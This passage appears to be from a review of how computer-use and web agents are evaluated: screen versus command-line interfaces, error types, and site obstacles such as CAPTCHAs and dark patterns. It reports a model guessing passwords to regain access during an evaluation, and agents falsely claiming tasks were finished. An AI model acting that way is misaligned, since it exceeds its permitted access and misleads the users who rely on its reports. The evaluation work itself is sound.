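In the study's main comparison, the best screen agent scored 59.1% and the best command-line agent scored 48.2%. That gap understates the effect of the interface, because the command-line agent had the newer model. The three models tested both ways scored 24 to 35 points higher on screen. Working by command line was faster, however. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task that way, and GPT-5.4 took seven and a half on screen.

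The better interface depended on the application. With GPT-5.5, commands beat every screen-based agent in four of the 12 categories of work: visual design, 3D modelling, documents and game development. One design task required a four-page diagram with named boxes and connecting lines. All the command-line agents completed it, while the screen-based agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. Adding four chapter labels to an audio project had the opposite result, because the available commands did not reliably create labels in the project file.

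The agent using the screen completed 15 of the 17 web tasks (88.2%), and the command-line agent completed 6 (35.3%). If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large would appear about once in 250 such tests, so it is probably real. But all 17 tasks used Chrome, and the command-line agent had only the Chrome commands that CLI-Anything provides, so the result is very weak evidence about how an agent would do with a website's own API.

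### The effect of missing commands

Zhou and colleagues suspected that many tasks had failed because the commands were incomplete. They listed every result the verifiers could check and found that the original commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of them. They then had Codex with GPT-5.5 add or repair commands until every result was achievable, and reran the test.

The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, about 10 points above the best screen-based agent. In Obsidian and Zotero, the two note-taking and reference applications, it rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. But its document score fell from 64.1% to 56.4% and its spreadsheet score from 47.2% to 41.7%, while its web score did not change.

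Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound because the repairs used information from the verifiers. Someone who writes commands for a real shop doesn't know in advance which records a tester will check. The repaired commands might do much worse on new tasks.

Even with commands for every checkpoint, the agent failed 31% of the tasks, since an agent must also choose and combine commands correctly. Missing commands don't seem to explain the low score on the web tasks, because supplying them made no difference.

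In the same study, the screen-based agent, GPT-5.4, also received step-by-step instructions with menu paths for 176 tasks. Its success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, though its average time fell by a fifth. This was less help than the command-line side received, because the instructions did not change the interface. Still, not knowing the procedure seems to have caused few of the screen-based agent's failures.

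These results don't test code in general, because the rules barred agents from programming freely. In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD design. The CLI-Anything command could not read FreeCAD's own file format and crashed, so the agent declared the task infeasible. An agent allowed to write a script could have tried FreeCAD's Python interface. Zhou and colleagues say their results don't describe agents with unrestricted tools.

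### Coding agents on a test built for screens

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) removed that restriction. It tested two ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, inside the OSWorld-Verified desktops, with the original instructions and no special tools for operating the screen. The table compares their scores with the published scores of screen-based agents that used the same models.

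| Model | By screen | Coding agent, original scoring | Coding agent, audited scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The audit changed the verdicts on the coding agents' work but not the work itself. The published data cover 710 runs, 355 for each agent. If the audit kept all the tasks, Codex gained a net total of about 63 successes and Claude Code about 66. The new verdicts removed roughly 70% of the gap between screen and code.

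OSWorld's checks can reject correct work because their developers had particular solutions in mind. In its audit of OSWorld-Verified, *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes a run that was marked as failed because the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. XLANG Lab found valid solutions that its developers had not thought of, such as changing the background of a code editor with an extension. In the order job, an agent that used the API could likewise cancel all 40 orders correctly and still fail if the verifier looked for cancellations in the administration site's activity log.

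The audited comparison favors the coding agents because the experiment corrected only their scores. Faulty checks also lower screen-based agents' scores, and *Agentic Reward Modeling* found 34 such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer models had even half as many, their screen scores would rise by about 5 points, and the gap would be 12 to 14 points instead of 7 to 10.

*WeaveBench* (2026) reports a rerun of OSWorld that avoids this problem. The screen-based and code-based agents both used GPT-5.5, and one model judge, checked by people, scored both sets of runs. The code-based agent never saw the screen but could control a browser through a programming interface. The paper concludes that the command line's advantage on OSWorld is "efficiency, not accuracy". The judge may have scored the screen-based agent slightly too low on impossible tasks, because it could miss a refusal that was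 visible only on the screen.

These results also depend on which tasks OSWorld includes. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of them need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the intended screen work in another 30%. The coding agents scored about 70% after the audit, which is higher than those figures would suggest. An agent can therefore score high on OSWorld with only modest skill at using a screen, unless the tester has ruled out code.

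Screen-based scores have since risen. By August 2026, the leaderboard Yutori copied listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without coding actions. To tell whether the gap has changed, someone would need to test a coding agent that runs the same model.

### Browsers and APIs on the same sites

Desktop tasks are a poor guide to websites, where a program usually can't edit the underlying files and depends on what the site's API allows. In *Beyond Browsing*, the 2024 study of the WebArena sites, agents with API access did better than those that only browsed, and agents with both did best. But the models were much weaker than 2026 models, and the browsing agents had few steps in which to finish each task.

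Bechard and colleagues ran a newer and larger comparison, with 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for workplace requests, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for accounts and stock. They adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from tests of web agents and rewrote the checks to query the platform directly. One agent used a browser, while the other wrote and ran code in a terminal, mostly to call the platform's API.

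| Model | Success by browser | Success by terminal | Browser cost per task | Terminal cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |

Three of the four models succeeded about as often with the browser as with code. Using the browser cost two to eight times as much. This isn't a strict comparison of screens with code, because the web agent could also read the page structure and run JavaScript in the page. An agent that had to click by pixel position might have done worse.

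The averages are equal, but the results differ widely by platform. Every model did better with the terminal on ServiceNow (by 16 points for Gemini) and with the browser on GitLab (by 10 points for GPT-5.4). When Bechard and colleagues repeated these two sets of runs three times, the standard deviations were at most 1.4 and 2.2 points, so both differences are too large to be noise.

The agents also solved different tasks. With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Some of these results would change in a second run, but others have a clear cause. Ten tasks required an administrator to act as another user, which the web agent could do in two clicks. The terminal agent failed all ten. It called what looked like the right address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed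 because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session. It did much better at filtering lists, since a filter takes only a few API calls.

A third kind of agent in this study, which used no information from the verifiers, shows the effect of missing commands. It had ready-made tools from public sources, including 83 for ServiceNow, but its overall success rate was only 33% to 39%. Asked to order an iPad Pro, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing orders, so it filed a support ticket instead.

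No suitable tool existed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. But even on the 444 tasks across all three platforms that every type of agent could in principle do, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 51.6% with the ready-made tools and 72.7% with the terminal. Many tools let the agent set only some of a record's fields, so a tool for the right operation could still be too limited for the task.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced all these tools with a single one that could send any request to the platform's API. With it, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the full set of tasks, slightly more than with either the browser or the terminal, at $0.15 per task. Opus 4.6 reached 79.2%. This agent had no shell and could not write scripts. Full access to the API mattered far more than the ability to program on these tasks, which mostly need only a few API calls. The order job might be different, because without a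 script the model would have to write each of the 40 cancellation requests itself.

### Phones and code editors

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* ran coding agents on Android phones. They received only text and sent commands through Android's debugging tool, while the screen-based agents tapped and swiped. The paper used two existing tests and wrote a third:

| Test | Best screen-based agent | Best code-based agent |
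|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| MobileWorld, 117 tasks | 43.2% | 51.9% |
| New suite, 45 types of task | 33.3% | 68.9% |

The new suite consists of jobs that phone apps handle poorly, such as deleting every file of one type or finding which apps may use the phone's location. A model wrote the tasks, people reviewed them, and the researchers confirmed that each could be done from the command line. The suite shows that commands are much better for some tasks, but it can't show how often phone users need those tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that favor commands.

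The agents being compared also ran different models. The best code-based agent on the two existing tests ran Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen-based agents ran open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The paper lists another screen-based agent with a reported score of 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but the paper's researchers could not reproduce it because the evaluation software is not public. The two-point lead on AndroidWorld is therefore almost no evidence about which interface works better.

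One way to find an interface's limits is to look for a way to do every task with it, as the paper's researchers did with the command line. They found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the remaining tasks involve pictures, sound or drawing, such as copying the details of a receipt from a photo.

Some of the strongest evidence that agents do better with code than with a screen alone comes from programming tasks. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 300 software engineering tasks in VS Code, a code editor. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22.9% using only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and 50.7% when it could also edit files and run shell commands directly. A specialized coding agent using the same model scored 48.8%.

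The gap was widest on tasks that consisted of writing or editing code. When completing a set of simple functions, agents scored 25% by screen and 100% with direct access to files. On a group of tasks that included changing the editor's settings, Sonnet 4 did about as well by screen (40.0%) as with the extra tools (38.3%).

The limit of 20 steps probably widened the gap, since that is very few for finding and changing several lines of code with a mouse. The models are also old, and even within the study the gap shrank from 35.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27.8 for Sonnet 4, about seven months later.

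In November 2026, the same two researchers described a very different situation in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). The paper cites ApprenticeBench, a test by the company NeoCognition, as showing that the strongest agents now do at least as well through the screen as through APIs. It gives no ApprenticeBench scores and does not describe the test's tasks or rules, so the citation is weaker evidence than the other results in this section.

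The paper also includes a small test of four tasks, such as finding the way through a 3D scene and marking objects in a video. The researchers built software that offered the same operations as on-screen controls and as text commands, so neither interface lacked commands the other had. With Gemini Flash models, the two interfaces scored within 4 points of each other on every task, and each scored higher on two. But the agent has to look at images in these tasks whichever interface it uses, and the tasks have little in common with cancelling orders on a website.

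### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares the screen and code scores of one model from each of four studies. The results range from a 35-point lead for the screen to a 28-point lead for code. The screen score in the second row comes from published results, and the experiment ran only the coding agent.

| Study | Model | What the code-based agent could use | Screen or browser | Code | Lead for code |
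|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | A fixed set of commands | 59.1% | 24.3% | −34.8 |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | Any program, audited scoring | 78.7% | 71.8% | −6.9 |
| Bechard and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Any program and the platform's API | 73.4% | 73.5% | +0.1 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Claude Sonnet 4 | File editing and a shell, plus the screen | 22.9% | 50.7% | +27.8 |

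The rules on what the code-based agent may use explain much of this. In the study by Bechard and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.9% with ready-made tools and 72.7% with a terminal, without using the screen in either case. That 40-point difference is larger than any gap in the table, so most of the 35-point deficit in the first row could come from the restriction to fixed commands. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) treats interface design as a separate research question. It keeps the task, agent and verifier fixed, and gives agents commands made for them. These include separate commands for checking the current state, and their error messages help the agent correct mistakes.

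Agents do best with code when the result is text, a file or a set of records that a program can reach. They do best with the screen when the result depends on something that exists only in the interface, such as a browser session or a drag-and-drop editor. Software engineering is an extreme case because its product is itself text, so it is a poor guide to how the two interfaces compare on a shop's website.

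Newer models have improved through both interfaces. The shrinking gap in *Programming with Pixels* suggests that screen skills were catching up by 2025. But in the June 2026 study, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doubled the command-line score with the same commands. So a newer model doesn't always shift the comparison towards the screen, and results from one generation may not hold for the next.

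Finally, the scoring in tests designed for screens can favour agents that use the screen. On OSWorld, the audit changed the coding agents' scores by 18 to 19 points. Bechard and colleagues also took tasks from tests for web agents, but they replaced the scoring checks, and most of their models did equally well by screen and by code.

For a website with a complete API, the study by Bechard and colleagues is the best guide because it used recent models, let agents write code freely and checked the resulting records. It suggests that a shop whose API covers every step of an order should expect browser and code-based agents to succeed at similar rates, and the code-based agent to cost less. If the API lacks a necessary operation, the average scores don't help, and the shop needs an agent that can use the site.

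### Checks for a fair comparison

A tester who wants to compare the interfaces, or judge someone else's comparison, can use these checks:

1. Both agents should run the same model with the same reasoning settings. The 59.1% and 48.2% in *GUI vs. CLI* come from different models, so their difference is not the effect of the interface.

2. Someone should complete every task through each interface before the test. If that is impossible for some tasks, the results should include one score for all tasks and another for those that both agents can do. The first shows what a user would get, and the second is a better measure of skill.

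3. The instruction should describe the result and include every detail that the verifier requires. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere labelled "Planet". The verifier also expected the internal name "Sphere", which the program assigns automatically when someone works on screen. The instruction didn't mention that name, and the command-line agent failed for using another.

4. The verifier should pass a correct solution from either interface and fail a harmful one. People should review failures from both agents without knowing which interface each used. They should also look for unwanted changes.

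5. The rules should list what each agent may do, and the tester should read the logs to see whether it complied. Zhou and colleagues enforced their restrictions through instructions to the model, which an agent can disobey. *HybridCUA* (2026) recommends treating access to an interface as part of the test's configuration, because a model's name doesn't reveal whether it could use a shell.

6. The agents need comparable limits. Twenty steps may be generous for an agent that writes scripts and hopeless for one that clicks. A limit on time or cost is usually fairer, and it should be high enough that few runs reach it.

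7. Both scores should count the same thing. The average OSWorld score that *HybridCUA* reports includes some partial credit, so comparing it with a strict success rate would be unfair.

8. The tester should explain how the tasks were chosen and report results for each type. A suite of bulk operations will favour code, just as a suite of drawing tasks will favour the screen. With only 17 tasks of one type, even a large difference says little about other sites or applications.

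9. If someone improves one interface after seeing the results, both agents should then face new tasks. Otherwise the improved interface has an advantage that it won't have in use, as the repaired commands did when they reached 69.3%.

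## Errors that web agents make

A web agent's score doesn't show why it failed a task. An agent that misses a button and an agent that forgets half the instruction both get zero, but their developers need to fix different things. Someone has to read the trajectories to tell these failures apart.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

An analysis of web agent errors should first check whether the agent was at fault. *Fara-1.5* and other studies use a model to look for errors, but a model or a person can only judge the agent fairly if the task was possible and the verifier was right. *WebFovea* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, found that 13 of its 100 public tasks had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. Another 16 involved sites that the researchers' network could not reach. Rosset and colleagues also treat sold-out products and searches with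 no matching results as outside the agent's control, but they count ignoring an available filter or giving up after one attempt as agent errors.

To find the first error that mattered, Gan and colleagues look for the earliest action, omission or unfounded belief that made success much less likely within the remaining steps. *EgoUseBench* (2026) adds the condition that the agent never corrected the error. Many errors do no harm. In *WebXSkill* (2026), prepared sequences of actions on WebArena's store-management site often ended with a failed click meant to close a menu, yet agents still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

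The following failed run of the order job is a made-up example. The agent uses the site through the screen, 40 orders qualify, and the site lists 20 per page.

| Step | What the agent does | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opens the order list, then the filter | The filter options |
| 3 | Clicks just below "Unpaid" | "Part-paid" selected |
| 4 | Clicks "Unpaid" | "Unpaid" selected |
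| 5–6 | Sets the date and applies the filter | 40 results, page 1 of 2 |
| 7–86 | Cancels the 20 orders on the page | 20 orders marked "Cancelled" |
| 87 | Clicks "Next page" | A loading sign above the same 20 orders |
| End | Replies "All 40 orders are cancelled" | |

The database still contains 20 open orders that the agent should have cancelled. The run was going correctly until step 87, when the agent mistook the old rows for the second page, which hadn't finished loading, and concluded that no work remained. This misreading is the primary cause of the failure, and it led the agent to falsely claim success. The misplaced click at step 3 didn't cause the failure, because the agent corrected it at step 4.

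Another reader might blame the missing final check, since reapplying the filter would have shown the open orders. Correcting either mistake would probably have saved the run, so under the rule, the earlier one counts as the cause. The missing check still belongs in the notes because it would catch other errors too. If the tester can restore the shop to its state before step 87, a better test is to make the agent wait for the page to load and see whether it then finishes the task.

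A second reader should label the same runs without seeing the first reader's labels. Suppose they agree on 38 of 50 runs, or 76%, and each blames misread pages for 40% of failures, lost requirements for 30%, early claims of success for 20% and misplaced clicks for 10%. By chance they would agree on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of runs, so Cohen's kappa is (76 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 0.66. How often they chose the same step is also worth reporting.

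Published shares of error types need some caution because reviewers can disagree a lot. Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer but don't report how often the reviewers agreed. When Rosset and colleagues asked people how well an agent had carried out a task, agreement (kappa) was only 0.36 to 0.45, lower than when they asked whether the agent had succeeded. Agreeing on the cause of an error is probably at least as hard.

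### Misplaced clicks

A screen-based agent can choose the right button and still click beside it, especially when controls are small or close together. In the trajectory, the agent names one target, but something else on the page changes or nothing does. If every click misses in the same direction, the problem is probably how the harness scales screenshots, not the model.

Misplaced clicks were a prominent problem for early agents. Cristescu and colleagues note that OSWorld's analysis of failures covered misclicks, lost keyboard focus and mishandled dialog boxes. In UI-CUBE, their own 2025 test, Claude Computer Use 4.0 completed 89.0% of simple tasks on a 1024×768 screen but only 37.5% of the same tasks on a 4K screen. They saw agents choose wrong positions more often at higher resolutions.

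ScreenSpot-Pro tests visual grounding by itself. A model has to locate controls in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, with 1,581 test items from 23 applications. OpenAI reported these scores in September 2026, all without extra tools:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |

Astra missed 7.3% of targets, less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's 23.1%. These are difficult targets in desktop software, so the score doesn't measure how often Astra would miss an ordinary button on a website. Unless the agent notices its misses, even rare ones matter in a job like the 40 cancellations, which takes 160 clicks.

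There is less evidence of such progress on websites. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) concluded that carrying out individual actions was still a bigger obstacle for web agents than planning, and recommended improving visual grounding, among other things. *OpenWebRL* (2026) examined 100 failed runs by versions of a small model on live sites and attributed 13% to grounding and interaction errors, such as clicking a neighbouring element or missing a small drop-down menu.

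An agent that selects elements by number can't miss by a few pixels, but it can still take invalid actions, such as commands with an invalid element or parameter. These caused 8.8% of the failures of the GPT-5.5 agent that Gan and colleagues studied, which selected elements this way. Agents can also click accurately but choose the wrong action. In Computer Agent Arena, Wang and colleagues saw agents click things that weren't controls and add text to a field when they should have replaced the existing text.

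### Misreading the state of a page

Web agents can misjudge the state of a page because a screenshot shows only one moment. The page may still be loading, a closed menu hides its options, and a form can look the same before and after saving. In a trajectory, this error appears as an action that relies on a change the last screenshot doesn't show.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu et al., 2025) tests whether models understand interfaces, separately from whether they can click accurately. It contains 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms, including the web. Some are about whether a control is switched on, and others are about which screenshot would follow an action. In the questions about reading an interface, red marks show the model where to look.

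The models were good at recognizing what controls do but struggled to identify the system's current state, predict the effects of actions and judge whether a task was complete. More accurate clicking would not fix those weaknesses. But the models date from 2025, and the questions cover phones and desktop software as well as websites.

Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed runs on copies of websites and found similar errors. About 7.8% of the runs failed mainly because the agent skipped a required entry, save, submission or confirmation in a form or edit, and another 3.9% because a click changed nothing and the agent didn't correct the problem. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running it.

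*OpenWebRL* found that agents were more likely to make interaction errors when they sent several actions before looking at the page again. In the order job, an agent that sent the four clicks for each order together would therefore be more likely to miss a failed cancellation.

Text feedback from the harness can help web agents. In *OpenWebRL*, a model trained without text reports of what each action had done had a success rate 5.2 to 8.0 points lower on three live-site tests than one trained with them. Screenshots evidently didn't always give the model the information that was in the reports.

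### Failing to find a control or follow the right order

An agent has to guess where to look for a control that is inside a menu, further down the page or on another page. When it guesses badly, it scrolls repeatedly, runs similar searches or returns to the same pages. An agent can also find every control but use them in the wrong sequence, such as cancelling a list of orders before filtering it.

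In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou and colleagues labelled the primary error in each of 80 failed screen-based runs by GPT-5.4. They counted 61.3% as workflow errors, which include doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation and stopping too soon. The other 38.7% were errors in navigation or in finding controls. In one of these runs, the agent had to blur the background in Zoom, but the setting was still off at the end.

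A sample of 80 gives a margin of error of about 11 points on these shares. The two types also overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure. Nearly all the tasks used desktop software, so the split may be quite different on websites. Step-by-step instructions barely helped, as the previous section showed, so many workflow errors probably came from carrying out the steps.

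The agent that Gan and colleagues studied had major trouble finding things on websites. The most common cause of its 102 failures, at 31.4%, was scrolling up and down without learning anything new or changing approach. In another 12.7%, the agent ran out of steps before reaching the necessary page or state. Together with repeated searches and navigation loops, these problems accounted for 50 of the failures.

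The harness may have contributed to the errors, because it gave the model a simplified text version of each page and at most 25 steps. The agent completed only 38% of tasks, even after people corrected the scoring. These percentages may not apply to GPT-5.5 in a better harness.

Written guides to the sites had mixed effects. With a guide, the agent completed 63 of 165 tasks, compared with 57 without one. It solved 20 tasks that it had failed without a guide but failed 14 that it had solved without one, so the net gain could easily be due to chance. On the 20 newly solved tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. In one task, an incomplete guide misled the agent into choosing a café without evidence that it was the nearest one to a library.

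The share of failures caused by poor navigation depends on the task and on what help the agent gets. *GTA* (2026) uses tasks that require information from several web pages, and in 90 of 100 sampled failures the agent didn't reach all of those pages. *WebNavigator* (2026) finds the target page and a route to it for the agent. With that help, choosing the wrong page, or none, caused 12.4% of the agent's failures on WebArena, while 58.7% happened after the agent had reached the right page, when it missed a condition, gave a wrong answer or misjudged whether it had finished.

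### Losing a requirement

An agent can satisfy most of an instruction and still fail because it drops one condition. It may mention the condition in its early reasoning but not account for it in its later choices or final check.

In a long run, the harness may have removed a condition of the task when it shortened the history. OpenAI says summaries of long coding sessions can leave out important details, so code-based agents have this problem too. Its Codex harness now offers an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the session.

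Wang and colleagues tested agents on tasks covering both websites and desktop software, and found that they often lost track of information in repetitive jobs, such as converting many files or compiling a season's sports statistics. Even Claude Sonnet 4 frequently forgot intermediate goals. The study tested models from 2025 and gives no counts for this error.

Agents also miss requirements in short runs. In an *OpenWebRL* example, a user asked for the closest five-star dentist to a particular zip code. The agent left the search location set to another town, filtered for five stars and declared success after four steps. In an eight-step example from *Fara-1.5*, a user wanted jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, but one of the agent's five listings was in nearby Verona. Checking whether the agent ever acted on the missed requirement can help show whether a long history is to blame.

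*OpenWebRL* attributes 27 of its 100 failures to reasoning errors or missing knowledge, mainly cases where the agent lost track of one of several conditions, such as price, color or size. Another 60 came from access problems, unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge. The remaining 13 were grounding and interaction errors, so reasoning errors were about twice as common among the failures the agent itself caused.

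Written reasoning seems to help an agent keep track of a task. Training one model without access to its earlier reasoning lowered its success rate on Online-Mind2Web by 23.7 points. Giving it the last two screenshots instead of one made no consistent difference.

Wang and colleagues found that when users left out a requirement, many agents guessed, although some asked. Users most often preferred agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. In the order job, asking whether a part-paid order counts as unpaid would be much better than guessing, because a wrong guess could cancel real orders.

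### Declaring success too early

A run ends when the agent outputs a final message reporting that the task is finished, even if it isn't. Agents often treat completing the steps as proof that the task succeeded. In these runs, the trajectory contains no evidence between the last action and the final message that the action worked.

Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that had to create three labels in an audio project and export them to a text file. It created the labels correctly, used an export dialog and declared the task done, but the file didn't exist. They counted such cases as workflow or navigation errors, so their figures of 61.3% and 38.7% don't show how often agents declared a task done too early.

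On websites, Gan and colleagues attributed 12.7% of failures to premature answers, while *GTA* found early stopping in 40% of failures. The studies used different tasks, and Gan and colleagues gave each run one primary cause, whereas *GTA* could count a failure under several categories.

An agent's report of its own progress is weak evidence of how much it has done. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed runs, and agents claimed to be at least 80% complete in 18 of them and 100% complete in seven. Among 40 failed runs that reached the step limit and had enough evidence to assess, the highest verified progress averaged 56.2%, and no run had completed the task.

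The opposite error is to fail after finding the answer or completing the task. In another run from the same audit, the agent found a driving time by step four but sent its final answer in an invalid format. Other agents finish the task, keep acting, and undo their own work. It therefore helps to record whether the task was ever complete, as well as whether it was complete at the end.

Agents would make fewer early claims if they had to check the page again before the closing message, as in the final check in the order job. If the task is a question, the agent should also compare its answer with the page, because the most common failure in *WebXSkill* was completing the procedure correctly and then reporting the wrong answer.

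### Errors that stronger models still make

*Fara-1.5* used a model judge to look for errors in runs by its own small models and by GPT-5.4. These are some of the results on Online-Mind2Web:

| Error in the run | Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | Fara-1.5, 27 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click missed the intended target | 45.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrong value or unmet requirement | 36.2% | 27.5% | 17.0% |
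| Answer contradicted the evidence | 41.2% | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| Part of the task left undone | 78.9% | 74.9% | 80.3% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the runs that contained an error, so they don't measure how often each model makes an error overall. Because one run can have several errors, the percentages also aren't comparable with those from studies that assign a single cause. A missed click may have had little effect on the outcome.

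The mix of errors differs between models. GPT-5.4's faulty runs were much less likely than the small models' to contradict the evidence or miss a requirement, but no less likely to leave work undone. Missed clicks were still common with GPT-5.4.

Agents have probably become better at clicking the right spot since then, given the ScreenSpot-Pro scores, but misplaced clicks were never their only problem. UI-CUBE's complex tasks were hard for people too, partly because some required them to format data by hand, but the 2025 agents achieved only 15% to 32% of the human success rate on these tasks, compared with 68% to 87% on simple ones.

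GPT-5.5 still repeated searches in loops, left forms unfinished and answered too early. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at remembering constraints when a user changes the task, but gives no measurement. There is good evidence that the newest models click more accurately, but none of these failure analyses covers Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so there is no good evidence that they have stopped making the other errors.

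## Obstacles that websites put in an agent's way

Even an agent that read every page correctly and never misclicked would fail some web tasks. The site might block it, show it a different page from the one the tester saw, or contain text written to mislead it. Tests of code-execution tasks mostly avoid these problems.

### Refused access

Many websites run scripts that look for automated browsers. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports about 15,700 such sites among the 100,000 most popular. A site that detects a bot may let it in, block it, or serve it an altered page. Altered pages are the hardest to spot in results, because the agent can report exactly what it saw and still get the answer wrong. The paper cites a finding that protected sites blocked basic scripted bots more than 75% of the time, but the rate may differ for agents that operate a full browser.

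Other sites show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues tested agents from 2025 on 225 of these puzzles. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best agent solved 40.0%. Even an agent that can solve a CAPTCHA should hand over to its user, because the site's operators want a person there.

Skyvern's *Web Bench*, a 2025 test on 452 live websites, separates failures of the agent from failures of the infrastructure, such as blocked sites, CAPTCHAs and logins that failed because the site detected a bot. Skyvern's agent reached more sites with one supplier's browsers than with another's, so part of an agent's score can depend on the browser service. The ranking warrants some caution because Skyvern sells web agents and its own browsers performed better.

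A check can also come late in a run. According to a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2025), sites may become stricter once an agent starts entering data. In Skyvern's test, some agents clicked "Submit" and assumed they had finished, although a CAPTCHA had appeared. A tester should record both the site's block and the agent's error in reporting success.

| What stops the run | What the trajectory shows | Count it against |
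|---|---|---|
| The site blocks the browser | A refusal page, usually at the start | The site, or the harness if the site admits other agents |
| A CAPTCHA | A puzzle, sometimes after the agent submits a form | The site |
| A login | A login page and no password to enter | The harness, or the agent if it had a password and didn't use it |
| A second factor, such as a texted code | A request for the code | The harness, if the agent has no way to ask its user |
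| Terms that forbid agents | Often nothing unusual | Nobody: the tester should drop the task |

An agent may also get past a barrier that it should have respected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version of the model that guessed common passwords, and then found another way in, after someone accidentally logged it out of a service during an evaluation. Such cases were very rare, but a verifier that checks only the outcome would pass them when they should fail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its training environments for computer use had inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and that the model then guessed credentials in other environments too.

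### Pages that change

A website can change between two runs, or show different pages to two visitors at the same time. *Emergence WebVoyager* found that more than 75 tasks in the original WebVoyager have fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers have moved the dates forward by different amounts, and a later date can make a task harder because the agent must click through more months in a calendar. The revised test sets the dates relative to the day of the run.

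A website's content can also depend on where and when an agent visits. ESPN's homepage shows or hides sports such as ice hockey depending on the visitor's location, and sites in the European Union may add a cookie banner. A search for locksmiths that are "open now" has different answers at noon and at midnight. These differences can make an unchanged agent seem to have got better or worse. Besides alternating between agents, a tester should run them all from the same country and report where and when they ran.

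An expired date in a task is a fault in the test, so the tester should repair the task and rerun every agent on it. But an agent is at fault if it ignores a change it can see, for example by reporting that it bought a product that sold out during the run.

### Actions that cannot be undone

After a bad run in a coding test, the tester can delete the container, but an email sent from a live site can't be unsent, and getting a payment back may take days. Tests on live sites therefore tend to stop before the last step, such as sending or paying, so their scores don't cover it. For example, one WebVoyager task told the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, though in tasks like this the test's makers often only wanted it to find a suitable one. An agent that took the word literally would have tried to pay.

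Hosted copies of websites let researchers test the last step of a task, such as placing an order. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 websites that store each session's changes separately, so many agents can place orders from the same starting state without affecting each other.

Retries are also dangerous when an action is irreversible. Suppose an agent clicks "Pay" and the page times out. The payment may have gone through, so a second click could charge the customer twice. Before retrying, the agent should look for the order in the account's history or ask the user. A double payment is the agent's fault even though the site caused the timeout, unless the harness repeated the click by itself.

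### Pop-ups and manipulative design

*BrowserArena*, which tested agents on users' own tasks on the live web, found that pop-up banners were one of three consistent causes of failure, along with CAPTCHAs and going directly to web addresses. Failing to close an ordinary pop-up should count against the agent, because people close pop-ups every day.

Some websites use dark patterns, which *SusBench* (2025) defines as manipulative designs that lead users to choices against their own interests, such as advertisements disguised as something else. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested how well these designs work on agents. The most effective type was obstruction, which makes the option a user wants hard to reach. It worked 97% of the time on average against one group of agents and 89% against another. Leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks when the dark patterns were removed, which is strong evidence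 that the designs caused the failures. The test didn't measure how often agents would meet such designs in ordinary use.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that agents succeeded less often as the number of dark patterns on a site rose. In one of its tests, three agents never fell for the dark pattern, but they never completed the task either. An agent can therefore have a low rate of being misled because it is too weak to reach the dark pattern, so testers should report that rate alongside the completion rate.

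If the agent could have reached the honest option, the failure should count against the agent. The site's owner is responsible for the design, but the user still ends up with an unwanted subscription.

### Prompt injection

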